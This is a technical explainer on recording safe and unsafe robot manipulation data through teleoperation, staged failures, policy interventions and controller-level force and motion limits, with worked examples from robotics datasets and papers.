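# Collecting Safe and Unsafe Interaction Data on Real Robots by Teleoperation and Constrained Exploration

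## What counts as safe and unsafe interaction data, and why record it on a real robot?

Interaction data are recordings of a robot touching, gripping and moving things. A recording counts as safe if nothing in it breaks a stated limit, and as unsafe if it shows a spill, a collision or a crushed object, or the moments that made one of these unavoidable. Robots that learn from data need both kinds, because safe recordings alone give little evidence of when an interaction becomes unsafe.

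The usual robot is an arm, a chain of motorised joints with a gripper at the end. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) used a typical set-up of a seven-joint arm on a fixed base, with one external camera and another on the wrist, each recording small colour images 15 times a second. The arm also reports its joint angles and how far its gripper is open. Some laboratories add more sensors. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot training data, describes force sensors that measure the overall load on the wrist or joints, touch sensors in the fingers that detect pressure and the start of a slip, and microphones that help detect collisions.

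A policy is the learned program that turns what the robot senses into its next action, typically a new target for the joints or the gripper's position. A trajectory is one recorded run, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T)$, where each $s$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings and each $a$ is the action taken in that state. At 15 steps per second, a 20-second lift gives 300 steps. In practice, the recording contains observations, which leave out parts of the full state. For example, a camera image doesn't show how the contents of a bag are arranged.

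In imitation learning, a person first demonstrates the task, often by teleoperation, which means controlling the robot in real time through a second arm, a headset or a joystick. Training then teaches the policy to give high probability to the action the person took at each recorded step. This is a weakness for safety because the data cover only the actions that people chose to take. If every operator lifts the bag gently, the data contain no example of a hard pull causing a spill.

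In reinforcement learning, the robot learns by trial and error instead of copying. It tries actions and receives a numerical reward based on the results. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard formulation, in which training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Trial and error produces bad outcomes, which are harmless in a simulator. On hardware, exploratory actions usually have consequences, so the robot has to explore cautiously. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that the resulting data cover very little of what the robot could do or encounter.

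### Failing the task and breaking a constraint

A task failure is a run that does not achieve its goal. A safety violation is an event that breaks a stated safety constraint, whether or not the task succeeds. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MANIGUARD*, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, score the two separately, which gives four possible outcomes. Take a robot whose job is to fetch a mug from a crowded cupboard without damaging anything:

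| | Constraint kept | Constraint broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Task achieved** | The mug reaches the counter and the other dishes stay where they were. | The mug reaches the counter, but the robot pulls it out so fast that a plate falls and breaks. |
| **Task not achieved** | The gripper closes on air beside the handle and the mug stays on the shelf. | The mug slips out of the gripper and smashes on the floor. |

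A run that breaks the plate can still count as a success. Across the policies that Peng and colleagues tested, 6 to 21% of successful runs violated the safety specification. Results were much worse for soft objects. In an early version of *SoftVTBench* (2026), a benchmark for handling deformable objects, a policy with only cameras reached its goal in 70.4% of runs but scored only 21.4% on the benchmark's safety measure, because it let objects slip or squeezed them too hard. Adding touch sensing raised the safety score to 35.6% but barely changed the success rate. Both benchmarks run in simulation, so their percentages are unlikely to match those of a given physical arm. The reason for the gap still applies, because checking that the mug is on the counter doesn't check whether the plate is intact.

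The opposite mistake is to call a policy safe because it does too little to cause harm, as when the gripper closes on air or the robot never moves. Some policies in *MANIGUARD*, tested without further training, looked 78 to 83% safe, yet they caused violations in 30 to 54% of the runs in which they engaged with the task. *SafeStage* (2026), another benchmark, guards against this mistake by considering the violation rate together with the success rate, and its main measure is the share of runs that are both successful and safe. Failed runs are therefore not necessarily useful as unsafe data, since even a thousand missed grasps may contain no violation.

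Someone also has to state the constraint. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes limits for tasks with sustained contact, such as inserting a peg or grinding a surface. These limits cover how large a force can get, how quickly it can rise and how much impulse it can deliver. A limit can be as simple as "no more than five newtons on this cable". Other constraints concern the order of events. One rule in *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) is that a robot that has touched raw food must not touch a clean bowl until after sanitising. A single image cannot establish that a robot broke this rule, because a gripper resting on a bowl looks the same whatever it touched a minute earlier.

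### The spill and the pull that causes it

Nakamura and colleagues illustrate the next distinction with an open bag of Skittles, which they later used in training a safety filter, a component that replaces actions it classifies as unsafe. The constraint is that no sweets leave the bag. The failure set consists of the states in which the violation has already happened, here those with sweets on the table, which anyone could label from a photograph.

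Now suppose the gripper takes the bag by its closed end and yanks it upwards. For a moment every sweet is still inside, but neither slowing down nor turning the bag will keep them there. The state at that moment is outside the failure set but inside the unsafe set, which consists of the failure set and all states from which no available action can prevent the violation. Calling a state *unsafe* in this sense is a claim about the future, and it depends on what the arm can do. A faster or more agile arm might still prevent the spill from a position in which a slower one could not.

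The mathematics comes from reachability analysis, a branch of control theory. Let $\ell(s)$ be a safety margin that is negative exactly in the failure set, and let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. Then define

$$V(s) = \min\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\}.$$

The value $V(s)$ is the smallest margin that the robot will meet if it acts as well as it can from state $s$ onward, and the unsafe set is every state where $V(s) < 0$. With the bag at rest, the margin is positive and the robot can keep it positive by staying still, so $V$ is positive too. Just after the yank, the margin is still positive, but every available action ends with sweets on the table, so the maximum inside the formula is negative and so is $V$.

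A simulated test by Nakamura and colleagues shows how large the gap can be. A robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them, and the researchers replayed a sequence of actions they knew was unsafe. Their detector for the failure set responded only at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen over. Their estimate of the unsafe set responded at step 14, as the blocks began to tip. For half of that recording, then, the outcome was already settled, at least by a learned model's estimate, but no failure was visible. Someone who labels only visible damage would mark all those steps as safe.

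A near-failure is a run that comes close to a task failure or a safety violation but recovers or is stopped by someone in time. For example, the sweets in a bag slide towards the opening as the arm lifts it, but the arm slows and they stay in. If the arm prevented the spill by its own action, it cannot have been in the unsafe set, because a safe action was still available. Comparing this run with a nearly identical lift that did spill locates the boundary of the unsafe set much more tightly than any number of gentle lifts could. If a person catches the bag instead, the state may have been unsafe even though nothing spilled, because the person's hand is not among the robot's available actions.

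### Why ordinary datasets hold so few unsafe examples

Ye and colleagues conclude that most robot datasets remain strongly biased towards successful expert demonstrations, and that the people who assemble them frequently discard failed and near-failed runs or label them only coarsely. Of the 44 entries in the survey's table of real-robot datasets, only RoboMIND and its successor RoboMIND 2.0 list failure labels. Two older collections of grasp attempts record whether each grasp succeeded, but a bad grasp is usually just a task failure rather than a safety failure.

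Discarding bad runs makes sense for plain imitation, because the policy copies whatever it trains on, including unmarked spills. Datasets made for safety work can exclude bad runs too. Peng and colleagues released 8,000 demonstrations with safety labels at every step, and kept a run only if it completed the task and broke no constraint. Training on these demonstrations made policies considerably safer, but the policies still violated the specification in 21 to 42% of the runs in which they engaged, and adding more of the same demonstrations did not eliminate the violations. Because the dataset contains only safe, successful runs, these results don't show whether unsafe examples would have worked better.

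Saving every run would help somewhat. Ye and colleagues describe ArmnetBench, a release of 3,118 policy runs on 12 tabletop tasks, each labeled with its outcome. Of these runs, 2,288 (73%) are failures, so failed runs seem to be plentiful when someone keeps them. But the outcome labels don't show whether anything was harmed or when a run became impossible to rescue. Logs from robots that work well also contain few violations, because skilled operators and cautious controllers avoid the states where violations happen. Zhang and colleagues name the scarcity of failure and near-miss contact data as one reason why safety lags in the large general-purpose models that control robots from images and spoken or written instructions.

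### Why use a physical robot at all

A simulator can produce failures without injuries or wear, run many copies in parallel, and give exact contact readings that a real arm cannot. But its errors keep it from fully supplying the missing examples of spills. Engineers can often correct errors of geometry, such as a wrong joint limit, by modelling the robot more carefully. Errors in how things move and push on each other are harder to remove, according to Ye and colleagues, and many simulators make them worse by simplifying contact or using coarse time steps to save computation.

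Contact is difficult to simulate because the physics changes abruptly. When a gripper touches a plate, it goes from free motion to impact and then to sticking or sliding, each governed by different equations. Forces are also very sensitive to small position errors when the surface is stiff. If the contact behaves like a spring with a stiffness of, say, 10,000 newtons per metre, an error of one millimetre changes the force by ten newtons, twice the limit on the cable mentioned above. A simulator can therefore predict the motion almost correctly and still be wrong about whether the robot violated a force limit.

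Nakamura and colleagues consider current simulators inadequate for dynamics such as those of liquids, and they expect that a hand-written model of the arm, the soft bag, the sweets and the table together would be extremely difficult to design. Real machines also have friction, motor delays and backlash (play in the gears). Wear changes some of these over time, and a simulator doesn't reproduce those changes unless someone programs them in.

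Spilling, slipping, crushing and knocking things over all depend on this physics, so simulators are least reliable for many of the events that safety researchers most want to record.

Peng and colleagues nevertheless put simulation first. They argue that robots cannot learn safety mainly from large numbers of real failures, because physical damage is expensive and hard to reverse, and the range of dangerous situations is vast. They are surely right that real failures cannot supply the volume of data needed. But their simulated and physical runs agreed only partially, and finding where a simulator is wrong also requires real failures.

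Recording data on a real robot takes a lot of money and labour even when nothing breaks. Kojima, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control*, say real-world data is often the most accurate source for training capable robots, and note that good demonstrations take intense labour and skilled operators. Ye and colleagues add that collection also requires hardware, maintenance, safety supervision, and resetting the scene after each run. A violation increases several of these demands at once, because someone has to clear up the spill or replace the mug, and perhaps repair the gripper, before the next attempt can start.

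The central difficulty of collecting unsafe data is that the most informative examples are also the most harmful to record. After ninety-nine gentle lifts, another adds almost nothing about when sweets spill. A lift that just tips them over the edge is much more informative, but someone has to let it happen. Spilled sweets take a few minutes to sweep up, but damage to glassware or the arm's own joints is more serious, and no responsible laboratory would injure a person to record an example of an injury.

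## How do people produce failures and near-failures by teleoperation?

A person steering the robot can let a lift go wrong and still stop the robot before anything expensive breaks. This makes teleoperation the most direct way to record failures on purpose, although its equipment and procedures come mostly from projects that aimed to record successes.

### One collection session

*DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes how 50 people recorded a large public dataset in 52 buildings over a year, using 18 identical set-ups. Each set-up has a seven-joint arm on a wheeled desk, with one camera on the wrist and two on tripods.

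The collector starts a session by wheeling the desk to a new scene, such as a cluttered kitchen counter. The collector then aims the tripod cameras, calibrates them with a checkerboard and types in all the tasks the scene allows. Before each run, a program picks one of these tasks at random so that people don't keep repeating the easy ones. It also occasionally prompts the collector to nudge the desk, change the lighting, or add or remove an object.

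During a run, the collector holds the controllers of a Meta Quest 2 headset. The gripper follows the movement and rotation of the collector's hand, and the controller also sets how far the gripper closes. The system works at 15 steps a second. It saves the video from every camera, the arm's measured state and the commands sent to the arm, and the collector marks whether the run succeeded. Collectors record up to 100 runs, or about 20 minutes of interaction, in one scene before moving the desk to the next.

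Someone has to reset the scene between runs. *Rollout then Recycle* (Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen, 2026) describes how, for the ArmnetBench release, one operator looked after three robot stations and placed the objects by hand in a new random arrangement before each policy run. The team did not record the starting positions, and some objects wore down over time. This matters for safety work because anyone comparing a spill with a near-failure needs to know whether the objects started in the same place and condition.

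After collection, dataset creators and later users decide whether to keep the failures. Khazatsky and colleagues released roughly 16,000 DROID runs that collectors had marked as unsuccessful, but did not count them in the dataset's stated size of 76,000. The training data for *MolmoAct2* (2026), a model that controls robots from images and instructions, includes 74,604 DROID runs, all successful.

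### What the operator can feel

A leader arm is a second arm that the operator moves by hand while the robot copies its joint angles. The operator feels the leader's weight, friction and joint limits. But unless the leader has motors that reproduce the force at the robot's gripper, squeezing a sponge feels the same to the operator as squeezing a wine glass.

A hand-held controller lacks even joint stops, since the hand moves through open air, though a program can make the controller vibrate on contact. With a headset that tracks bare hands, the operator holds nothing and relies on the picture. In *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026) steered a humanoid robot this way. In one successful handover, both arms stretched almost to their joint limits, which was not obvious from the video. A leader arm with matching joints would probably have stopped the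 operator's hands.

Missing force feedback matters most once the gripper touches something. Many arms use impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a spring and damper pulling towards a target position that follows the operator's hand. When the gripper reaches a table it stops, but the operator can keep lowering the target. With a stiffness of, say, 1,000 newtons per metre, a target one centimetre below the tabletop presses the gripper down with 10 newtons, and a target three centimetres below presses it down with 30, but the video looks the same in both cases. At that stiffness, a cable with a five-newton limit reaches it when the target is half a centimetre below the point of contact.

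An operator without force feedback may therefore exceed a force limit during a run that everyone marks as safe. If the file holds both the commanded and measured positions, someone who knows the stiffness can later estimate the force from the difference. This argument rests only on mechanics. To measure how much harder people press with each device, the same people would have to use each one to do the same task with the same arm, with a force sensor at the wrist.

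Teleoperation also has failures of its own. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), an experienced operator failed one of 20 manual trials because of a self-collision, in which parts of the robot hit each other. The study lists the feedback available to the operator, the robot's reach and its ability to detect collisions among the main influences on whether such a run succeeds.

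### Keeping accidental errors

Unintended failures take the least effort to collect. About 17% of the released DROID runs are marked unsuccessful, and when Narayanan and colleagues reviewed 100 teleoperated runs in which the humanoid was meant to put an object into a box, 28 had failed. Such runs record the states that people reach while trying to do the task properly, such as an unstable grip or a premature release. They probably include few hard yanks or fast collisions, because operators avoid those.

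Policy evaluations also produce many failures. What the recordings can be used for depends on the difficulty of the task. In ArmnetBench, all 270 policy attempts to clip a cable failed, so the 50 demonstrations were the only successes to compare them with.

When the operator stops a run also affects the recordings. Selvaraj and colleagues cut successful runs at the moment of completion but let failures continue until the operator ended them. A model could learn that a long, idle ending means failure without learning anything about the failure itself, so they advise users to clip the runs or match their lengths.

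Stopping a failing run early can leave too little of the failure on record. In the robot tests of *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), operators stopped failing runs so soon that only 9 to 14% of the frames, about two seconds, came after the failure began. A failure monitor did worse on the physical robot than in simulation. To check whether the small number of robot runs explained the gap, the researchers trained the monitor on equally few simulated runs. They concluded that the shortened recordings were the cause instead.

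### Staging errors on purpose

An operator can produce a particular error on purpose, for example by closing the gripper beside the handle, letting go too early or pouring past the cup.

*Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents ViFailback, a dataset of 5,202 real runs of the two-armed robot ALOHA. The runs cover 100 tasks, such as pouring, opening drawers and placing a test tube in a rack; 4,545 failed and 657 succeeded. People teleoperated 4,995 of them. The other 207, on six of the tasks, came from π0.5, a general-purpose policy that the researchers had fine-tuned on the successful teleoperated runs.

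Even if all 207 policy runs failed, at least 4,338 teleoperated runs (87%) must also have failed. That rate is too high to be accidental for a task as simple as putting a marker in a cup, so the operators probably staged most of these errors. About 71% of the runs last between 4 and 12 seconds, and the whole set totals roughly 14 hours.

Zeng and colleagues sort the failures into four types:

- In a task-planning failure, the robot goes for the wrong object or place, does the steps in the wrong order or leaves one out.
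- In a gripper-pose failure, the gripper doesn't reach the right position or angle.
- In a gripper-state failure, it doesn't open or close properly, or not far enough.
- "Human intervention" here means a disturbance from outside that stops the robot from continuing, whereas elsewhere the word usually means a rescue by the operator.

These types don't depend on whether anything is damaged, so a marker that lands beside the cup could fall into the same category as one that knocks the cup off the table.

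Annotators and a language model turned the runs into 58,128 questions and answers about what went wrong and how to correct it. The researchers used most of them to fine-tune a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. When the fine-tuned model supervised π0.5 on three new tasks, with 21 attempts at each, π0.5's success rate rose from 51–52% to 73–75%. The fine-tuned model also averaged 93.7% on the project's own multiple-choice test, but that result is less informative because only 5 of the benchmark's 22 tasks were new to it.

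For *WorldLine*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) collected about 200 hours of deliberate failures, including missed grasps, slipping objects and collisions. They used this data to train a world model, a learned model that predicts what the robot will observe after a given action, but did not give it labels for which runs had failed.

Researchers can stage and record anything on the list as many times as they want, using cheap props in place of glassware. But staging misses the errors that nobody thought to list. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives a small example of how hard these are to foresee. Six policies learned to handle a bowl from identical data, yet one missed the bowl nine times during evaluation and three never missed it.

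### Approaching a violation and stopping short

For a near-failure, the operator moves the robot towards a violation but reverses before it happens, for example by tilting the open bag and then levelling it. These runs record the last safe states before the unsafe set and leave no mess to clear up. They contain no data from beyond the boundary, so a model trained only on them would have to extrapolate to predict where the spill begins. Props can extend these runs slightly. With a sealed bag, for example, the operator can carry out the whole motion of a spill without losing any sweets.

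Reaction time limits how closely an operator can approach a force limit. People take roughly a quarter of a second to respond to what they see, and any video delay adds to that. If the gripper is pressing on the cable, again with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, and the operator is moving the target at five centimetres a second, the force grows by 12.5 newtons in that quarter of a second. An operator who waits to see the cable give will overshoot a five-newton limit, while a cautious one will stop well short of it. Few recordings therefore come from just below the limit, where they would be the most useful.

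### Taking over from a failing policy

An operator can also let a policy run and take control when it is about to fail, which is called an intervention. The recording shows the states the policy reached through its own errors and the operator's attempt to recover from them. It doesn't include any violation that the operator prevented. It also doesn't show whether the policy would have recovered without help, so some interventions may have been unnecessary.

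Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *FailPoint-X*, removed that doubt by working in a simulator, where they could let the policy fail and then return to an earlier moment. An annotator watched each failed run and marked an interval in which the failure must have begun, usually 10 to 40 frames long (half a second to two seconds at 20 frames a second). The simulator then restored the scene at ten random moments within the interval. From each one, the operator had up to 90 seconds to try to finish the task with a SpaceMouse, a sprung knob that controls motion in all directions.

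The operator succeeded in about 89% of recovery attempts, so most of these failures were still reversible. That is plausible for a missed grasp or a misplaced object, but a falling glass would leave far less time to react. The collection took 14.0 hours of active control and 5.4 hours of annotation, and produced 2,400 accepted recoveries from 2,823 attempts. The log also includes the unsuccessful attempts, which show which failures the operator could not reverse, at least on that try.

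A physical robot cannot be returned to exactly the same state, so the operator normally gets one attempt per failure and has to choose the moment live, which usually means watching the robot constantly. *ARMADA* (2025) replaces this with a failure detector that compares each run with earlier successful ones and calls an idle operator when it detects a problem. The detector's threshold then affects which states get recorded, because if the alarm comes late, the operator arrives after the best chance of a near-failure has passed.

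### Failure counts in large datasets

Public datasets now include thousands of failed real-robot runs, produced in very different ways. The figures for REBOOT and the 2026 AgiBot World release for reinforcement learning come from a comparison by Li and colleagues.

| Dataset | Failed runs kept | How the failures arose |
|---|---|---|
| DROID | About 16,000, beside 76,000 successes | Errors during ordinary teleoperation |
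| ViFailback | 4,545 of 5,202 | Teleoperated and probably staged; at most 207 from a policy |
| ArmnetBench | 2,288 of 3,118 policy runs | Policies' own errors during evaluation |
| AgiBot World 2026 RL | 1,369, plus 10,684 intervention segments | A policy's own errors, with people taking over |
| REBOOT | 1,080, each with a human recovery | Errors that researchers introduced on purpose |

The table omits RoboMIND because its failure labels alone don't show how many of its runs failed. Stated totals also need checking because they can count the same run more than once. RH20T's reported total of 110,000 trajectories counts each camera's video separately, and Khazatsky and colleagues put the number of distinct runs at about 13,000. One version of ArmnetBench likewise stores every run three times, once per camera. The table counts failed tasks, not safety violations.

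### Do staged failures differ from a policy's own?

An operator staging a missed grasp knows where the handle is and deliberately moves the gripper to one side of it, while a policy that misses may pause, drift or repeat the attempt. If staged and real failures look different, a detector trained on staged failures may miss real ones.

In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) tested failure detectors on two sets of real-robot images. People produced the failures in RoboFail by teleoperation, while those in UR5-Fail came from a policy running by itself, which the researchers consider more realistic. Their own detector judged 86% of the steps correctly in RoboFail and 77% in UR5-Fail. Of the nine detectors they ran on both sets, six did worse on UR5-Fail, and the three that did better scored below 50% on RoboFail. This seems to support the objection, but the two sets also differ in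 their tasks and cameras.

Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) found the opposite in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*. They measured how often a detector gives an abnormal moment a higher score than a normal one, where guessing would give 50%. Their detector reached 70.5% on BotFails, a set of staged errors in ten household and industrial tasks, and 86.7% on errors that a policy made while soldering. Two competing detectors also scored higher on the policy's errors. Rolland and colleagues describe these errors as more realistic but less varied, and the lack of variety may have made them easier to detect.

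Neither comparison isolates the effect of staging. Doing so would require collecting both staged failures and failures the policy makes on its own, using the same robot, tasks and cameras.

How often each error occurs is easier to check. In one simulated block-sorting task from *WorldFailBench* (2026), five policies all failed most often when grasping the small block. An operator who staged every error on a list equally often would record too few failures at that step and too many at others. Pacaud and colleagues compared failures they had generated automatically with a policy's own failures. They labelled three failed runs of the policy on each of 92 simulated tasks and found that the overall mix of failure types was similar. But two sets of failures with the same mix of types can still differ in how the arm moves.

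Staged runs should work well for learning the physics of spilling, since a bag spills the same way whether a person or a policy yanks it, as long as the runs include the speeds and angles the robot will really use. But predicting when a particular policy will fail requires that policy's own failures. It makes sense to log those first, then stage more errors around the steps where they cluster.

### Feedback after each run

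Novices often finish a task with jerky or hesitant motion, and nobody notices until a reviewer checks the files. Narayanan and colleagues built a system that gives the operator feedback right after each run. A vision-language model looks at frames taken every 2.5 seconds and estimates which step of the task the robot has reached. Other software checks the robot's logs for commands near their limits, jerky motion, rapid opening and closing of the gripper, and stalls, using thresholds set from expert runs. A language model then writes advice, such as gripping an object at its far end to leave room for the receiving hand.

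In the sample of 100 runs with 28 failures, the system caught 24 of the failures and wrongly flagged two successes. It missed failures mainly when something blocked the camera's view or the error was subtle. The system saves the expert's attention, but it was slower than a person. Its comments took 43 seconds to arrive after a run of about 50 seconds, or 20 seconds if the analysis started during the run, while an expert needed about 15 seconds to review a run.

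Three novices then tried the system. On the handover task, the one who received feedback succeeded in 87% of 30 runs, compared with 67% and 53% for the two who did not. This is weak evidence that feedback helps, because only one person received it on that task and may have been better anyway. The measure of success was also not independent of the system, which counted the errors in each run. A run with no more than three errors was a success. Narayanan and colleagues present the trial as exploratory, and they did not test whether the resulting demonstrations produce better policies.

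As good feedback helps operators improve, they produce fewer accidental failures, so their clumsy early runs are worth saving as unsafe data. The system also doesn't measure contact force, so an operator who moves smoothly and steadily but presses too hard would get no warning. Even a correct comment would come after the damage, whereas researchers have tried live damage readings in simulation.

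## How do preset force and motion limits let a robot explore without doing damage?

A person steering a robot chooses every move and can stop a lift that is going wrong. When a robot learns by trial and error, nobody chooses its individual moves, and many of the early ones are close to random. Engineers therefore set limits on force, speed, position or predicted risk before the first run, and the policy can try anything within them. This is called constrained exploration. Limits on predicted risk, as in Recovery RL and SRL-VIC, rely on a model that must first learn from unsafe examples. Engineers set force and motion limits directly as numbers, so these limits work from the start of training.

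### Five layers of limits

A careful set-up combines several limits, because each one misses something. From the outermost to the innermost, they are:

1. A workspace box confines the gripper to a small region around the task. In AutoSERL, a system for training robots on hardware, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, let the gripper move 3 cm to either side and 16 cm down when inserting a plug, and tilt by only about half a degree. But the socket is inside the box, where the gripper can still crush it, and the arm's elbow can hit things outside.
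2. Speed and joint limits cap how fast the arm moves and how far each joint turns. They make collisions gentler, but a gripper that creeps downwards can eventually press as hard as a fast one.
3. A limit on the commanded target keeps the position that the controller pulls towards close to the gripper's actual position. This bounds a steady push, though not the impact when a moving arm first touches something.
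4. A force threshold ends the run when a sensor reading gets too high. By then the force has already occurred. The threshold also misses damage that takes little force, such as a mug slipping out of the gripper.
5. The robot's own protective stop halts the arm when the built-in software detects a collision or an overload. Its purpose is to protect the arm and the people nearby, so a wine glass can break long before it triggers.

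A robot can still cause a violation without reaching any of these limits. For example, it can slowly tip an open bag of sweets using almost no force and without leaving the box, and nothing stops it unless its tilt is also limited.

### Keeping the target close to the gripper

The third layer matters most during contact. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that later systems reuse. SERL is a software package for reinforcement learning on real arms, and it controls the arm at two levels. The policy sets a new target for the gripper ten times a second, and an impedance controller running 1,000 times a second pulls the gripper towards that target.

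As in teleoperation, the gripper presses hard on a tabletop if its target is far below the surface. With a spring stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, a target 5 cm down produces 100 newtons of force. A softer spring would reduce the force but also make the arm less accurate. Luo and colleagues wanted to insert circuit-board connectors with sub-millimetre precision, so they limited how far the spring could stretch instead.

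Let $e$ be the distance between the gripper and its target along one axis. The spring and damper together produce the force

$$F = k_p e + k_d \dot{e},$$

where $k_p$ is the stiffness, $k_d$ is the damping and $\dot{e}$ is the rate at which the error changes. At every tick, the software moves the target closer if necessary, so that $|e| \le \Delta$. The spring can then contribute at most $k_p \Delta$. The damper's share depends on how much the error can change between two ticks. The largest possible change is from $-\Delta$ to $+\Delta$, a difference of $2\Delta$. At a control frequency $f$, this happens in $1/f$ seconds, so $|\dot{e}| \le 2\Delta f$. Adding the two parts gives

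$$|F| \le k_p \Delta + 2 k_d \Delta f.$$

For example, with $k_p = 2{,}000$ N/m and $\Delta = 5$ mm, the steady push is at most 10 newtons, however far below the table the policy puts its target. With $k_d = 80$ N·s/m and $f = 1{,}000$ Hz, the damping term could add as much as 800 newtons, but only if the error reversed completely in one tick, which would require the gripper and its target to pass each other at ten metres per second. At a relative speed of ten centimetres per second, the damper adds 8 newtons. During steady contact the error doesn't change, so the damper adds nothing.

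The bound is therefore tight for sustained pushing but very loose for brief spikes. SERL also smooths the target between policy steps, which makes sudden reversals less likely. The bound does not cover the feed-forward force or the correction for the arm's own motion that the full controller adds.

Luo and colleagues apply the limit inside the fast controller instead of restricting the policy to small steps, because fragile parts such as circuit boards can require a $\Delta$ of only micrometres. If each policy step could cover at most 50 micrometres, crossing 10 cm would take 2,000 steps, or more than three minutes. With the limit in the controller, the target can advance by 50 micrometres at each of the 100 ticks in a policy step, as long as the gripper keeps up. The policy can then cover 5 mm per step and cross the same distance in two seconds. Once the gripper meets the board and stops,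 the target stops 50 micrometres ahead of it.

They also did not want to rely on a force sensor for the limit. Sensors can be noisy and hard to calibrate, and a threshold does not specify how the robot should move after reaching it.

Luo and colleagues tested the controller on a Franka Panda, a seven-joint research arm, by commanding it to keep moving into a hard surface. In the log, the software held the target back during contact but not during a fast movement through free space. They then trained policies for three tasks, each starting from 20 demonstrations. Training took 20 minutes for inserting a circuit-board component, 31 minutes for routing a cable, and 105 minutes for a pair of policies that moved an object between two bins. All the policies succeeded in 100 out of 100 test runs. The limit left the robot enough freedom to learn these tasks, but success rates and training times don't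 measure how hard it pressed while learning.

### The momentum of the arm

The preset limit covers only the force from the controller, but an object hit by a moving arm also has to stop the arm's mass. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish the brief peak force at first contact from the sustained force that follows, since either can damage a workpiece.

We can estimate the peak force by treating the arm as a mass $m$ moving at speed $v$ and the surface as a spring of stiffness $k$. If all the arm's kinetic energy goes into compressing the surface, then $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 = F^2/2k$, so the peak force is $F = v\sqrt{mk}$. A 3 kg mass moving at 25 cm per second into a surface with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre produces a peak of 43 newtons, more than four times the steady limit in the example above. These numbers are also illustrative, but in this model halving the speed always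 halves the peak force.

SERL's limit does little to slow the arm before contact. With $\Delta$ at 5 mm and 100 ticks per policy step, the policy could command a move of half a metre in a tenth of a second before the limit took effect. Speed has to be limited another way, usually by restricting the size of the policy's steps. In AutoSERL, Liu and colleagues set a scale of 1 cm per step for the Franka arm. At SERL's ten steps a second, that would be roughly 10 cm per second, and the peak force in the same model would be 17 newtons.

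Some controllers limit the target's speed as well as its distance from the gripper. One is PA-RL, which Liu, Solak and Ajoudani (2026), in *Potential-Field Action Representation for Reinforcement Learning in Contact-Rich Manipulation*, tested on inserting a peg into a hole. The policy shapes a field of attracting and repelling points, and the controller turns the field into a moving target. Software caps the target's speed at $v_{\max}$, keeps it inside the workspace and lets it lead the gripper by at most $\ell_{\max}$. The spring force therefore cannot exceed $K_p \ell_{\max}$, where $K_p$ is the stiffness. Along one axis, the energy in the system is

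$$\tfrac{1}{2} m v^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} K_p d^2,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the gripper and the target. The cap on the lead limits only the spring's energy, in the second term. The energy of the moving mass is separate, although the speed cap limits how quickly the moving target can add energy to the system. The policy learned in simulation and then completed all nine insertions on a real arm, so the trial and error itself never took place on hardware.

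Zhang and colleagues describe another safeguard, the energy tank, which is a software budget for the energy the robot can put into its surroundings. It helps limit impacts and keep the force from growing uncontrollably.

### A limit that tightens on contact

A fixed limit has to suit both free movement and contact. If it is low enough for a delicate part, it may make the arm sluggish elsewhere. Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *SHaRe-RL*, avoid this compromise by measuring the contact force and lowering the limit as the force rises:

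$$F_{\text{lim}} = \alpha(|F_{\text{meas}}|)\, F_{\max}.$$

Here $\alpha$ equals 1 when the robot touches nothing, and $\alpha$ falls towards a smaller value as the measured force grows. The software applies the limit separately along each axis.

When the contact is rigid, the controller measures at each tick the force it commanded at the previous one. If the policy keeps requesting more force than the limit allows, the force keeps changing until it equals the limit computed from it, at the fixed point $F^* = \alpha(F^*) F_{\max}$. For illustration, if $F_{\max} = 50$ N and $\alpha(F) = 1/(1 + F/10)$, with $F$ in newtons, the fixed point satisfies $F^2 + 10F - 500 = 0$, which gives 17.9 N. The force at successive ticks is 50, 8.3, 27.3, 13.4, 21.4 and so on, alternating above and below 17.9 N as it converges.

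The force settles only if the limit doesn't change too sharply with force, that is, if $|\alpha'(F^*)|\,F_{\max} < 1$. In this example, the left side is 0.64. Stranghöner and colleagues use an exponential curve for $\alpha$ that levels off above zero, with limits of 30 newtons in free space and 5 newtons in contact. With these limits, a plain exponential that fell to zero would give a value of 1.8, and in this idealised model the force would keep oscillating.

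A weakness of this scheme is that the limit drops only after the sensor has registered contact, so the first force in the example is the full 50 newtons. $F_{\max}$ therefore has to be low enough for the object to survive it briefly, with some margin for the arm's momentum.

To test the limit, Stranghöner and colleagues commanded a UR3e, a small industrial arm, to push against a rigid stop with 20 newtons. Over 20 trials, the measured force took an average of 0.3 seconds to settle within one newton of the 5-newton target, and then stayed close to it. That delay would be fine for a connector housing but is long enough to crack something brittle.

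The adaptive limit also made demonstrations easier to record than a fixed limit like the one in HIL-SERL, a successor to SERL in which a person corrects the robot during training. Operators completed every demonstration with the adaptive limit, in 4.5 seconds on average. With the fixed limit, they completed 90%, in 5.2 seconds on average, and the rest timed out.

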